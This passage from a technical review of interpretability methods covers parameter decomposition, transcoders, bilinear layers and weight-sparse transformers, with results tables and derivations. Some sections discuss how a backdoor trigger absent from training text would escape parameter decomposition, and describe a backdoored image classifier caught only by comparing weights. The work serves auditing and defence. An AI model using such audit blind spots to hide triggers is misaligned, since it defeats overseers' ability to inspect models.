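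The parts are fixed, but nobody can tell from a part's two vectors when that part will matter. That information is in a separate network, which is no easier to read than the original weights.

### Accounting for weights and accounting for behaviour

Bushnaq and colleagues measured how well the model predicts new text when it runs on various selections of its parts. The last column gives the share of the original training compute after which the model had first reached the same loss:

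| What the model runs on | Loss (nats) | Training compute recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Original weights | 2.71 | 100% |
| All parts, without the leftover matrices | 2.72 | 82.4% |
| All parts, with unimportant ones weakened at random | 2.84 | 26.9% |
| Only parts with an importance above 0 | 2.94 | 11.8% |
| Only parts with an importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8.0% |

The parts account for nearly all the weights, and together they behave almost exactly like the original model. But a readable explanation of an input would use only the 205 or so parts that matter for that input, and with those parts alone the loss rises by 0.23 nats. This means the model gives the correct next token about 21% less probability on average (geometric mean). The compute column makes the increase look large because loss falls slowly late in training. For comparison, replacing activations in just one layer of GPT-4 with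 a sparse autoencoder of 16 million features recovered 10%, though figures for such different models aren't strictly comparable.

VPD's training leaves out runs that use only the important parts. Bushnaq and colleagues write that training directly on those runs would have made the loss on them almost perfect, without the parts capturing any more of the real computation. The 0.23 nats is therefore a fairer estimate of what the important parts miss.

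Components that add up exactly to the original weights are not necessarily meaningful, and the exact sum is no evidence that they are. To show this, Bushnaq and colleagues describe a decomposition with one component for each passage in the training data. Each component produces the right output on its own passage and counts as unimportant everywhere else. One more component makes up the difference between their sum and the original weights. This decomposition needs only one component on each passage, but it is a lookup table that reveals nothing about how the network works. It fails only when someone weakens the unimportant components in other combinations.

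VPD passes that test up to a point. The researchers let an adversary improve its choice of strengths for different numbers of steps and measured the KL divergence from the original model's predictions:

| Adversary's steps | KL divergence |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.83 |
| 40 | 1.35 |
| 80 | 3.84 |
| 160 | 25.3 |
| 320 | 40.2 |

A model that guessed all 50,277 tokens with equal probability would have a divergence of at most 10.8, and setting all 24 matrices to zero gives 67.2. Some combinations of supposedly unimportant parts are therefore essential to the model. Bushnaq and colleagues don't know how robust a good decomposition needs to be. They suggest it should at least withstand the changes people would realistically make when studying or editing a model, which are unlikely to be as damaging as an adversary's.

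### What the parts respond to

A language model labeled each part using 30 passages where that part mattered and the tokens that tended to occur there. Many MLP parts have a clear role. One part in the third layer's first MLP matrix responds mainly to verbs. In "I'd like to do something like this", it responds strongly to the first "like" and only weakly to the second, which isn't a verb. Others respond to emoticons or to brackets that need closing.

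To test how coherent each part was, the researchers gave a language model a group of passages and asked it to pick the one where the part was unimportant. Guessing would be right 20% of the time. The parts scored about as well as features from conventionally trained transcoders when the researchers ignored importances below 0.1, but much lower without that cut-off. They consider the cut-off justified because it barely changes the decomposed model's loss.

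VPD can also split attention layers, which transcoders don't split. A query part and a key part in the second layer make tokens attend to the tokens just before them. Removing the query part sharply reduced this attention in every head that showed it, so studying the heads one at a time would have shown only fragments of a single behaviour.

Another query part in that layer has a read direction that picks out "is", "seems" and similar verbs. It usually affects the output only when key parts detect an earlier word such as "it" or "there".

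### Six parts or 150?

After "The princess lost", the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586. Bushnaq and colleagues searched for the smallest set of parts that preserves this prediction and found a set of six, which form two easily understood routes. In the first, a part of the first layer's MLP responds to "princess" and leads to a second part, which responds to female names and other words about women. Attention then carries this information to the next word. In the second route, the verb part responds to "lost" and leads to a part that promotes pronouns.

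With only these six parts, the model gives "her" a probability of 0.895, higher than the original model does. This is suspicious because the set leaves out the parts that favour other answers. When an adversary set how strongly to include the remaining parts, the probability fell below 0.0005. When the researchers used an adversary to select the set, it had 150 parts and kept the probability at 0.443.

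The six-part explanation is partly right, since removing the attention layer's output part for "femaleness" from the full model changes its top prediction to "his". But the six parts leave out much of what the model does, even on a three-word prompt. Bushnaq and colleagues think that much of the earlier work on circuits has the same problem, because researchers usually test only whether a selected set of units is enough to produce an answer.

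The second case study was about closing an angle bracket, as in "< u , v >". Here the set had 158 parts, and most seemed to specialise in closing brackets or similar symbols. Removing one part from the third layer's MLP and one from the fourth's lowered the probability of ">" from 0.547 to 0.046. The model then favoured other closing symbols, so these two parts seem to determine which kind of bracket it closes.

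### Changing one association by hand

If a part really reads one pattern and writes another, it should be possible to change what it writes and leave the rest of the model alone. Bushnaq and colleagues tried this on a part in the third layer's second MLP matrix that matters at the start of emoticons, such as the colon in ":)". They replaced its write vector with the direction for the token "o", so that the model would complete emoticons as surprised faces:

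$$W' = W - \left(u_c + \alpha\,\frac{e_o}{\|e_o\|}\right)v_c^\top$$

Here $e_o$ is the unembedding vector of "o", and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the edit. This part's reading $v_c \cdot x$ is negative on emoticons, so the minus sign before $\alpha$ makes the edit raise the model's score for "o".

The edit worked. Colons and semicolons appear in plenty of ordinary text where the model should not predict "o", so a rule about tokens could not have achieved the same result. The part's read direction must therefore distinguish emoticons from these other uses.

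The researchers compared the manual edit with LoRA, a standard method that trains a small addition to a weight matrix. With ten training examples, LoRA disturbed nearby tokens less than the manual edit but disturbed the rest of the text more. With 947 examples, LoRA disturbed both less. A manual edit could therefore be useful when training examples are scarce. However, the researchers chose emoticons because the model seemed to have only a few parts for them, and most associations may not be so neatly separated.

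### How VPD compares with transcoders

Bushnaq and colleagues also trained per-layer and cross-layer transcoders on the same model and replaced all four MLPs at once. VPD's parts increased the prediction loss less than transcoders with the same number of active features did, whether the researchers counted active units per matrix, per MLP or by the number of weights they contain.

The comparison favoured VPD because VPD learns to match the model's final predictions, while the transcoders learned to match each MLP's output. VPD's training run was also 26 times as long as that of the transcoders, which trained on only 500 million tokens.

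When the researchers trained transcoders to match the final predictions too, VPD lost its clear lead. The best per-layer transcoders raised the loss by 0.18 nats when each received the original model's activations, as in training. But transcoders trained this way raised the loss by 2.9 to 3.5 nats when their inputs contained the errors of earlier transcoders. Those trained on inputs with errors did well on such inputs but badly on clean ones, evidently because they had learned to compensate for one another's errors as well as to imitate the MLPs.

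VPD's increase stayed between 0.32 and 0.42 nats in both situations, and also when the researchers replaced only one MLP. VPD's parts still run through the model's own neurons, so they have less room to compute something different. These increases are larger than the 0.23 nats from running all 24 matrices on their important parts, even though this comparison changed only the MLPs. The paper doesn't explain the difference.

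VPD may also give a more definite count of the parts. When Bushnaq and colleagues varied the number of available parts from half to four times the usual number, VPD consistently used between 6,500 and 7,000 (counted slightly differently from the earlier 10,000). The transcoders used nearly all their features, however many they had. One reason is that a transcoder can replace a general feature with several narrow ones. In VPD, such narrow parts would be active together whenever their importance was low, making their combined output too large.

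A stable number of parts doesn't mean that the parts are the same each time. The researchers repeated the decomposition with different random starting values, matched each vector to the most similar one in another run and averaged the cosine similarities:

| | Average similarity between runs |
|---|---|
| VPD, write vectors | 0.48 |
| VPD, read vectors | 0.52 |
| VPD, whole rank-one parts | 0.28 |
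| Per-layer transcoders, trained on final predictions | 0.44 |
| Per-layer transcoders, trained on MLP outputs | 0.81 |
| Cross-layer transcoders, trained on MLP outputs | 0.61 |

VPD scores far above the 0.01 that whole parts score before training, but conventional transcoders are much more consistent. Those transcoders were small, with about 4,000 features each, and the wide transcoders that Shabalin and Piotrowski tested had many features that did not recur.

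The low consistency also weakens another argument for VPD, that its parts split less than a transcoder's features do. Bushnaq and colleagues found that 57.0% of a small transcoder's features had more than one close match in a larger transcoder, a sign that features had split. For VPD, the share was 2.7%. But they counted a match only if the similarity was above 0.5, and even the best match between two VPD runs is typically around that level. Many parts probably have no match, which would keep the share low even if parts had split.

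The researchers aren't sure there is a single correct decomposition. A network may have many sets of parts that describe it equally well, in which case two people could read different lists of parts from the same weights and both be right.

### From parts to associations

A rank-one part belongs to a single matrix, but an association in an MLP passes through two matrices and the nonlinearity between them. A part of the first matrix reads a direction in the residual stream and writes to a pattern of neurons, and a part of the second reads a pattern of neurons and writes to the stream. To trace the association from "princess" to "female", one has to connect a part of the first matrix to a part of the second.

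Let the parts of the first matrix be $u_c v_c^\top$, and let a part $d$ of the second matrix read the neuron pattern $q_d$. Leaving out biases, its reading is

$$q_d \cdot \sigma\!\left(\sum_c (v_c \cdot x)\,u_c\right)$$

The nonlinearity $\sigma$ acts on the sum over all the first matrix's parts, so the effect of any one of them on part $d$ depends on the others and can't be expressed as a fixed weight. For example, if a ReLU neuron activates only when its input exceeds 1, neither of two parts that each supply 0.8 would activate it alone, but together they would give it an activation of 0.6.

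VPD keeps the model's real neurons, so what happens at them is still hard to describe. This is a disadvantage compared with transcoders, whose features each combine an input direction and an output direction.

Outside the MLP's nonlinearity, fixed weights are still available. Apart from normalisation, a part that writes to the stream and a later part that reads from it have an ordinary virtual weight. Query and key parts also have one for each attention head and each distance between tokens. With $u_Q$ and $u_K$ as the parts' write vectors in that head, it is

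$$u_Q^\top R_\tau\, u_K$$

where $R_\tau$ is the rotation that the model applies to tokens $\tau$ positions apart. Multiplying this by the two parts' readings gives their exact contribution to the attention score. Bushnaq and colleagues used these numbers to find which key parts work with the query part for "is" and "seems". They still needed activations to decide whether each contribution usually raises or lowers attention.

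For MLPs, the researchers traced connections with gradients, which describe how strongly one part influences another on a single prompt. They stress that gradients don't explain how a part's activation follows from the earlier ones. This would be simpler to explain if few parts contributed to the same neurons, so they estimated how often two parts of the MLP's first matrix make large contributions to the same neurons at the same time. In the first layer, most pairs interacted very little, but a small group of parts interacted with nearly all the others. The estimate doesn't measure whether these interactions affect the model's predictions.

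A grouping method can combine parts that regularly matter together into larger components that span several matrices. It merges parts when doing so shortens the description of which ones matter on each token. One group in the bracket example includes parts from two attention layers, and all of these parts respond to opening angle brackets. But the method compares parts only at the same token position. Bushnaq and colleagues rarely used the groups because single parts were usually clear enough.

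### Associations that the text never uses

VPD learns which parts matter from text, so it can easily miss an association that the text rarely uses. A fact that comes up once in ten million tokens would have appeared about 1,300 times during VPD's training, far more often than in the transcoder studies. But even if that fact had its own part, with an importance of 1 on those tokens and 0 on all others, the part's average importance would be 0.0000001. That is a tenth of the cut-off that Bushnaq and colleagues use to decide whether VPD is using a part. They use a cut-off because there is typically a sharp gap in average importance between the parts in use and the rest, but it would also exclude the part for this rare fact.

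VPD is unlikely to find a separate part for each rare fact. Allen-Zhu and Li measured a storage capacity of 2 bits per parameter. At that rate, the 28 million decomposed parameters could store up to 5.6 million facts of 10 bits each. VPD used only about 10,000 parts, so if the model stores many facts in these parameters, it must store most of them using combinations of more general parts. Neither of the circuits the researchers traced in detail involved recalling a fact.

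A secret trigger phrase that never occurs in the text would be even harder to find. The weights that respond to it would count as unimportant everywhere, and nothing in training would encourage VPD to put them in a part of their own. Because VPD keeps the leftover matrices small, those weights would probably end up scattered among parts with other roles. Unlike a transcoder, which could omit the association entirely, VPD's parts and leftovers are guaranteed to contain it somewhere, but that guarantee wouldn't help an auditor locate it.

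Bushnaq and colleagues suggest two ways to narrow the search. One is to run VPD on a chosen kind of text, which should take less computation and would recover only the parts relevant to that text. The other is to decompose the change in weights from fine-tuning, the further training that adapts a finished model. That change could be much simpler than the full weights, and a trigger added during fine-tuning would depend on it. VPD would still need text on which the change affects the model's output.

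Sparse weight decomposition, a method from August 2026, needs much less text. It writes each weight matrix approximately as a product of two matrices whose entries are mostly zero:

$$W \approx AB$$

Column $i$ of $A$ and row $i$ of $B$ form a rank-one part that connects a few input coordinates to a few output coordinates. For a single matrix, this decomposition can match a transcoder's accuracy with less than 1% of the data, and one variant uses no data. Replacing every attention and MLP matrix at once requires some further training of the nonzero entries.

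A method that splits a weight matrix without using data can't miss an association just because a sample of text lacks it. But it also can't use information about which parts matter on which inputs to choose between possible splits, and a part with few nonzero entries doesn't necessarily have one clear role. Each coordinate on the neuron side of the matrix corresponds to one neuron with its own nonlinearity. But a concept on the residual stream side may be a direction that involves hundreds of coordinates, so even the simplest association could need many nonzero entries.

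## Can a network be built so that its weights are easier to read?

Researchers can design a network so that its weights are easier to read, whereas transcoders and parameter decomposition start from a finished network built for performance. Bilinear layers replace the MLP's nonlinearity with a product, so linear algebra can describe exactly what each layer computes. Weight-sparse transformers keep the nonlinearity but have far fewer connections.

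### Replacing the nonlinearity with a product

A bilinear layer is a gated MLP without the nonlinearity on its gate:

$$\text{MLP}(x) = W_{\text{out}}\big((W_{\text{gate}}\,x) \odot (W_{\text{in}}\,x)\big)$$

Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024), in *Bilinear MLPs enable weight-based mechanistic interpretability*, worked out how to read such a layer. Suppose neuron $i$ has the reading vectors $g_i$ and $r_i$ and the output vector $v_i$. To find out what makes the layer write along a direction $u$, such as a token's unembedding vector, one adds up the neurons' contributions:

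$$u \cdot \text{MLP}(x) = \sum_i (u \cdot v_i)(g_i \cdot x)(r_i \cdot x) = x^\top Q\,x$$

$$Q = \tfrac12 \sum_i (u \cdot v_i)\big(g_i r_i^\top + r_i g_i^\top\big)$$

The matrix $Q$ has one number for every pair of input dimensions. It is symmetric, so it splits into perpendicular eigenvectors $q_j$ of length 1, each with an eigenvalue $\lambda_j$:

$$u \cdot \text{MLP}(x) = \sum_j \lambda_j\,(q_j \cdot x)^2$$

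Each term projects the input onto one direction, squares the result and scales it. Computing the terms requires no data, and their sum exactly equals the layer's output along $u$ for every input.

For example, a neuron with reading vectors $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$ computes $x_1 x_2$. Its matrix is

$$Q = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0.5 \\ 0.5 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

with an eigenvalue of 0.5 along $(1, 1)$ and one of −0.5 along $(1, -1)$. After scaling both vectors to length 1, this gives

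$$x_1 x_2 = 0.5\left(\frac{x_1 + x_2}{\sqrt2}\right)^2 - 0.5\left(\frac{x_1 - x_2}{\sqrt2}\right)^2$$

On the input $(3, 2)$, the two terms are 6.25 and −0.25, which add up to 6. On $(3, 0)$, they are 2.25 and −2.25, which cancel. The neuron's output is nonzero only when both inputs are nonzero, but neither eigenvector shows this by itself, because each one's term is nonzero even when $x_1$ is the only nonzero input.

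### Reading image classifiers and small language models

Pearce and colleagues first trained small bilinear networks to recognise handwritten digits. Only a few eigenvalues per digit were large, and discarding the rest barely changed the accuracy. The top eigenvectors looked like pen strokes or whole digits, and those from different training runs had cosine similarities of 0.8 to 0.9.

The weights also revealed how the network would respond to unusual inputs. When the network was trained without added noise, some eigenvectors were concentrated on pixels at the edge of the image, which are active in fewer than 1% of the training images. Without running the network, Pearce and colleagues used these eigenvectors to design patterns that made it misread digits.

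Pearce and colleagues also studied a six-layer language model with 33 million parameters, trained on children's stories. One feature in the output of an MLP becomes active on words such as "not" when the model was tending to predict a word like "bad", and makes words like "good" more likely instead. Its two largest eigenvalues are 0.62 and −0.66, nearly the same pattern as for $x_1 x_2$. A sentiment alone activates both eigenvectors about equally, so their contributions cancel, while adding a negation activates mainly the positive one. The researchers say they cherry-picked this example.

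They also tested many features in three language models with up to 335 million parameters. Wherever a feature was active, they compared its activation with an estimate from its top two eigenvectors. The correlation was above 0.75 for most features. But a correlation of 0.75 accounts for only 56% of the variance, so using only two eigenvectors introduces an approximation error that using all of them avoids.

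The features came from sparse autoencoders, which learn from text. For one layer, training the autoencoder 16 times as long raised the average correlation from 0.17 to 0.59, although its reconstruction error fell only from 0.17 to 0.15. The split into eigenvectors is exact for any direction, but in a deep model people still use data to choose which directions to analyze.

### Where the exact split stops helping

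Like the singular value decomposition of a skip matrix, this split finds only perpendicular directions, so it can't recover overlapping features. Suppose an output should respond to any of the three keys from the earlier two-dimensional example. Its matrix is

$$k_1 k_1^\top + k_2 k_2^\top + k_3 k_3^\top = \begin{pmatrix} 1.5 & 0 \\ 0 & 1.5 \end{pmatrix}$$

Every direction is an eigenvector of this matrix with the same eigenvalue, so a reader cannot tell from the matrix that there were three keys or where they pointed.

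Unlike a transcoder's error, the error from leaving out small eigenvalues has a limit that holds for every input. If every omitted eigenvalue is at most 0.01 in absolute value, leaving them out changes the output for an input $x$ by at most $0.01\,\|x\|^2$. That limit may be too loose to be useful, because a normalised vector of 512 numbers typically has a squared length of about 512, which gives a limit of about 5.

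Stacked layers are harder to read because each bilinear layer can double the highest power of the input, so three layers can multiply eight input values together. For a network 256 dimensions wide, with a constant added to the input, a full table of these products would have about $2 \times 10^{19}$ entries per output. Dooms, Gauderis and colleagues (2025), in *Compositionality Unlocks Deep Interpretable Models*, found the most important directions of such a network without writing out the table. In a three-layer network that reads house numbers from photographs, they removed about 70% of the dimensions without losing accuracy. They also found that the first two layers mostly add up simple patterns, which they could not see when they decomposed each layer separately.

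Nissen Gonzalez, Albuquerque and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Two Networks the Same?*, compare whole networks of this kind using only their weights. They trained an image classifier to answer "9" whenever a small black diamond appeared in the image. They couldn't detect the change by comparing outputs on clean images, but they detected it by comparing the weights, and traced it to the output for 9. An auditor would need an earlier version of the network to make this comparison, and the similarity score doesn't show what the trigger is.

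### What bilinear layers cost

Bilinear layers perform almost as well as the gated layers in current language models. In Pearce and colleagues' tests of models with about 30 million parameters, a standard gated model reached the bilinear model's final loss with 6% fewer passes over the data. When both models trained for the same amount of time, the difference nearly disappeared. Dooms and colleagues' bilinear image networks scored 1.5 to 2.2 percentage points below ReLU networks of the same depth.

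Riggs (2026), in *Tensor-Transformer Variants are Surprisingly Performant*, trained models with about 500 million parameters and found almost no difference between bilinear and gated MLPs. Models that also had polynomial attention, which would be necessary for reading the whole model, needed about 4% more data. Allowing for differences in speed and parameter count, he estimates that this kind of attention is anywhere from 15% worse to 10% better. Nobody has shown that these results hold at the size of today's leading models.

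### Training with most weights at zero

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI trained transformers on Python code and, after each training step, set all but the largest weights in every matrix to zero. They started with all weights in use and gradually reduced the share they kept, to about 1 in 1,000 in the sparsest models. With so few connections, a neuron can't easily spread one concept over many dimensions.

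The model also has a separate table that records, for every pair of tokens, how likely one is to follow the other. Associations like the one from "apologize" to "for" would mostly be in this table, where anyone can look them up, so the MLPs don't have to store them.

To measure how readable the models were, Gao and colleagues wrote 20 simple tasks, such as choosing the right closing quotation mark. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit, or set of units, that could do the task with every other unit fixed at its average activation. These circuits had about one-sixteenth as many connections as those in ordinary models with the same overall prediction loss.

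The quotation-mark circuit has only nine connections. One MLP neuron detects an opening quotation mark of either kind. Another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. A later attention head uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies the value of the second to the end of the string, where it determines the closing mark. These components have 41 connections in total, few enough that Gao and colleagues think someone could find the circuit without any examples of the task. They doubt this would work for their other two case studies. In one, a circuit that counts nested brackets, the main components have 283 connections.

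Understanding the bracket circuit made it possible to predict mistakes. The circuit averages a signal for open brackets over the whole text, so a long list should dilute the signal and make the model close too few brackets. The full model made this mistake, and so did ordinary models of similar ability.

Weight-sparse models are easier to read, but they need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of the same ability, partly because graphics processors handle scattered zeros inefficiently. At a fixed total size, setting more weights to zero made the circuits smaller but the predictions worse. Making the model wider with the same number of nonzero weights improved both, but Gao and colleagues had trouble keeping the models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights.

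### Small circuits can mislead

A circuit can be small and easy to understand without showing how the full model works. In *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, Drori (2026) trained two-layer sparse models on simple stories and mostly reproduced the finding that their circuits are smaller. He then tested whether the circuits behaved like the full models.

In one test, he searched for a circuit that performs a task the model never learned. The circuit had to continue "when rita went to the woods," with "when" and the same sentence about a man with "is". About 30 units were enough for over 95% accuracy. A sensible version of the task, choosing "she" or "he", took about 10. The search can therefore create new behaviour by choosing what to remove.

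Some units also played different roles in the circuits than in the full model. In one circuit, a unit seemed to detect questions, but it didn't in the full model. In another, an attention head attended equally to every word, although in the full model it attended mainly to the name.

The clearest failure involved sentences like "when leo went to the shop, mia urged him". Drori searched for circuits using only sentences in which the two people had different genders. In those sentences, a circuit can predict the pronoun either by matching the gender of the first name or by choosing the opposite gender to the second. When both people had the same gender, the full model still gave the right pronoun an average probability of 81%, so it couldn't have been relying on the opposite-gender rule. But many of the 77 circuits that passed the accuracy test had learned that rule.

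Drori set the removed units to zero, while Gao and colleagues kept them at their average. He writes that averages might have given more faithful circuits, but with about 100 units in the circuit for the pronoun task. One commenter was surprised that zeroing produced smaller circuits, because it had generally produced larger ones in their own experiments. Another had seen similar problems with parameter decomposition and recommended letting an adversary choose which of the remaining units to remove. Bushnaq and colleagues' explanation of "The princess lost" became much larger under such a test.

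Drori faults the method of finding circuits, not the training of sparse models. The model's own connections are exact, and the error comes from selecting a few of them. It is unknown whether sparse models would still have much smaller circuits under a stricter test.

### Describing weights one at a time

In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) set a single nonzero MLP weight to zero and record where the model's predictions change, without choosing a task or circuit beforehand. A language model then reads the most affected passages and writes up to 100 short rules for when the weight matters, such as "the current word is 'import' or 'from'".

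A good rule should apply where the weight has most of its effect, and the weight should have little effect elsewhere. Suppose removing a weight raises the loss. If restoring it only where the rule applies removes 80% of that increase, and restoring it only where the rule doesn't apply removes 10%, the rule scores 0.8, the lower of 0.8 and 1 − 0.1. A rule needs at least 0.75 to pass, and it fails regardless of its score if it applies to more than half of all tokens.

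The researchers then tested each weight's best rule on new text. They used the sparse code model from Gao and colleagues, a sparse and a dense (ordinary) model from Drori, and Pythia-70M, another dense model:

| Model | Weights that passed on one new sample | Weights that passed reliably on ten |
|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues, sparse | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Drori, sparse | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Drori, dense | 9.0% | 1.5% |
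| Pythia-70M, dense | 5.0% | 0.4% |

The paper's abstract gives the share for sparse models as 12% to 31%, which matches neither column. A conference abstract for the same work, *The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable* (2026), gives 17% to 35%, which matches the single-sample test. The exact size of the sparse models' advantage is uncertain, but the advantage held with four different language models writing the rules. The choice of language model changed the shares by up to 30 percentage points.

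Part of the gap arises because a single weight in a dense model usually has an effect so small that it is hard to distinguish from noise. Individual weights are therefore the wrong units for reading dense models, and the low shares for these models don't rule out readable content.

Even a perfect rule gives only half of an association, because it describes when a weight matters but not what the weight does then. Most of the rules also just check for particular tokens, so they can't express ideas such as "this name refers to a person". Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim add that all the weights set to zero are trivially interpretable. By that measure, a model with 99% of its weights at zero would be at least 99% interpretable even if nobody understood the rest.

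### From readable networks to ordinary ones

A readable network can show that a simple method is enough for a task and suggest what to look for in an ordinary model, as the bracket circuit did. But an ordinary model trained on the same text may use a different method, so a list of associations read from one network doesn't apply to the other.

One option is to convert a trained model to use bilinear layers, which have no nonlinearity in the gate. Pearce and colleagues gradually removed this nonlinearity from TinyLlama, a model with 1.1 billion parameters, while training it on another 400 million tokens. Its loss ended up about 0.05 higher than that of a copy that kept the nonlinearity and had the same extra training. This suggests that a bilinear layer may not require training from scratch, although *Tensor Methods for Language Models* (2026), a survey, states that it does. The extra training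 changes the weights, so a readout would describe the converted model rather than the original.

In *Converting MLPs into Polynomials in Closed Form*, Belrose and Rigg (2025) leave the original network unchanged and derive the quadratic function that best approximates it. They can then read that function's eigenvectors. Their approximations explain over 95% of the variance in the outputs of the networks they studied. This extends the eigenvector method to ordinary MLPs, but it also reintroduces reconstruction error, and rare associations could be in the variance the approximations don't explain.

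Gao and colleagues trained a new sparse model alongside an existing dense one. At every layer, small learned maps called bridges translate the activations of each model into those of the other. They then changed a unit in the sparse model that tracks the type of quotation mark and translated the change into the dense model, which became much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single quotation mark. A similar edit, meant to make the model end a line of code with a colon, had a weaker effect. These early results suggest that some of the sparse model's units correspond to directions in the dense model, but they don't show that the connections between those units also have counterparts there.

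*Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) trains an existing model further to make its attention sparse. When the researchers compared the resulting circuits in GPT-2 with the strongest attention connections in the original, only 40% to 50% matched. They expected this because they wanted to reorganise the model's computation into a simpler form, not preserve it. Half or more of the connections in the new circuits could therefore mislead someone who wants to know how the original GPT-2 works.
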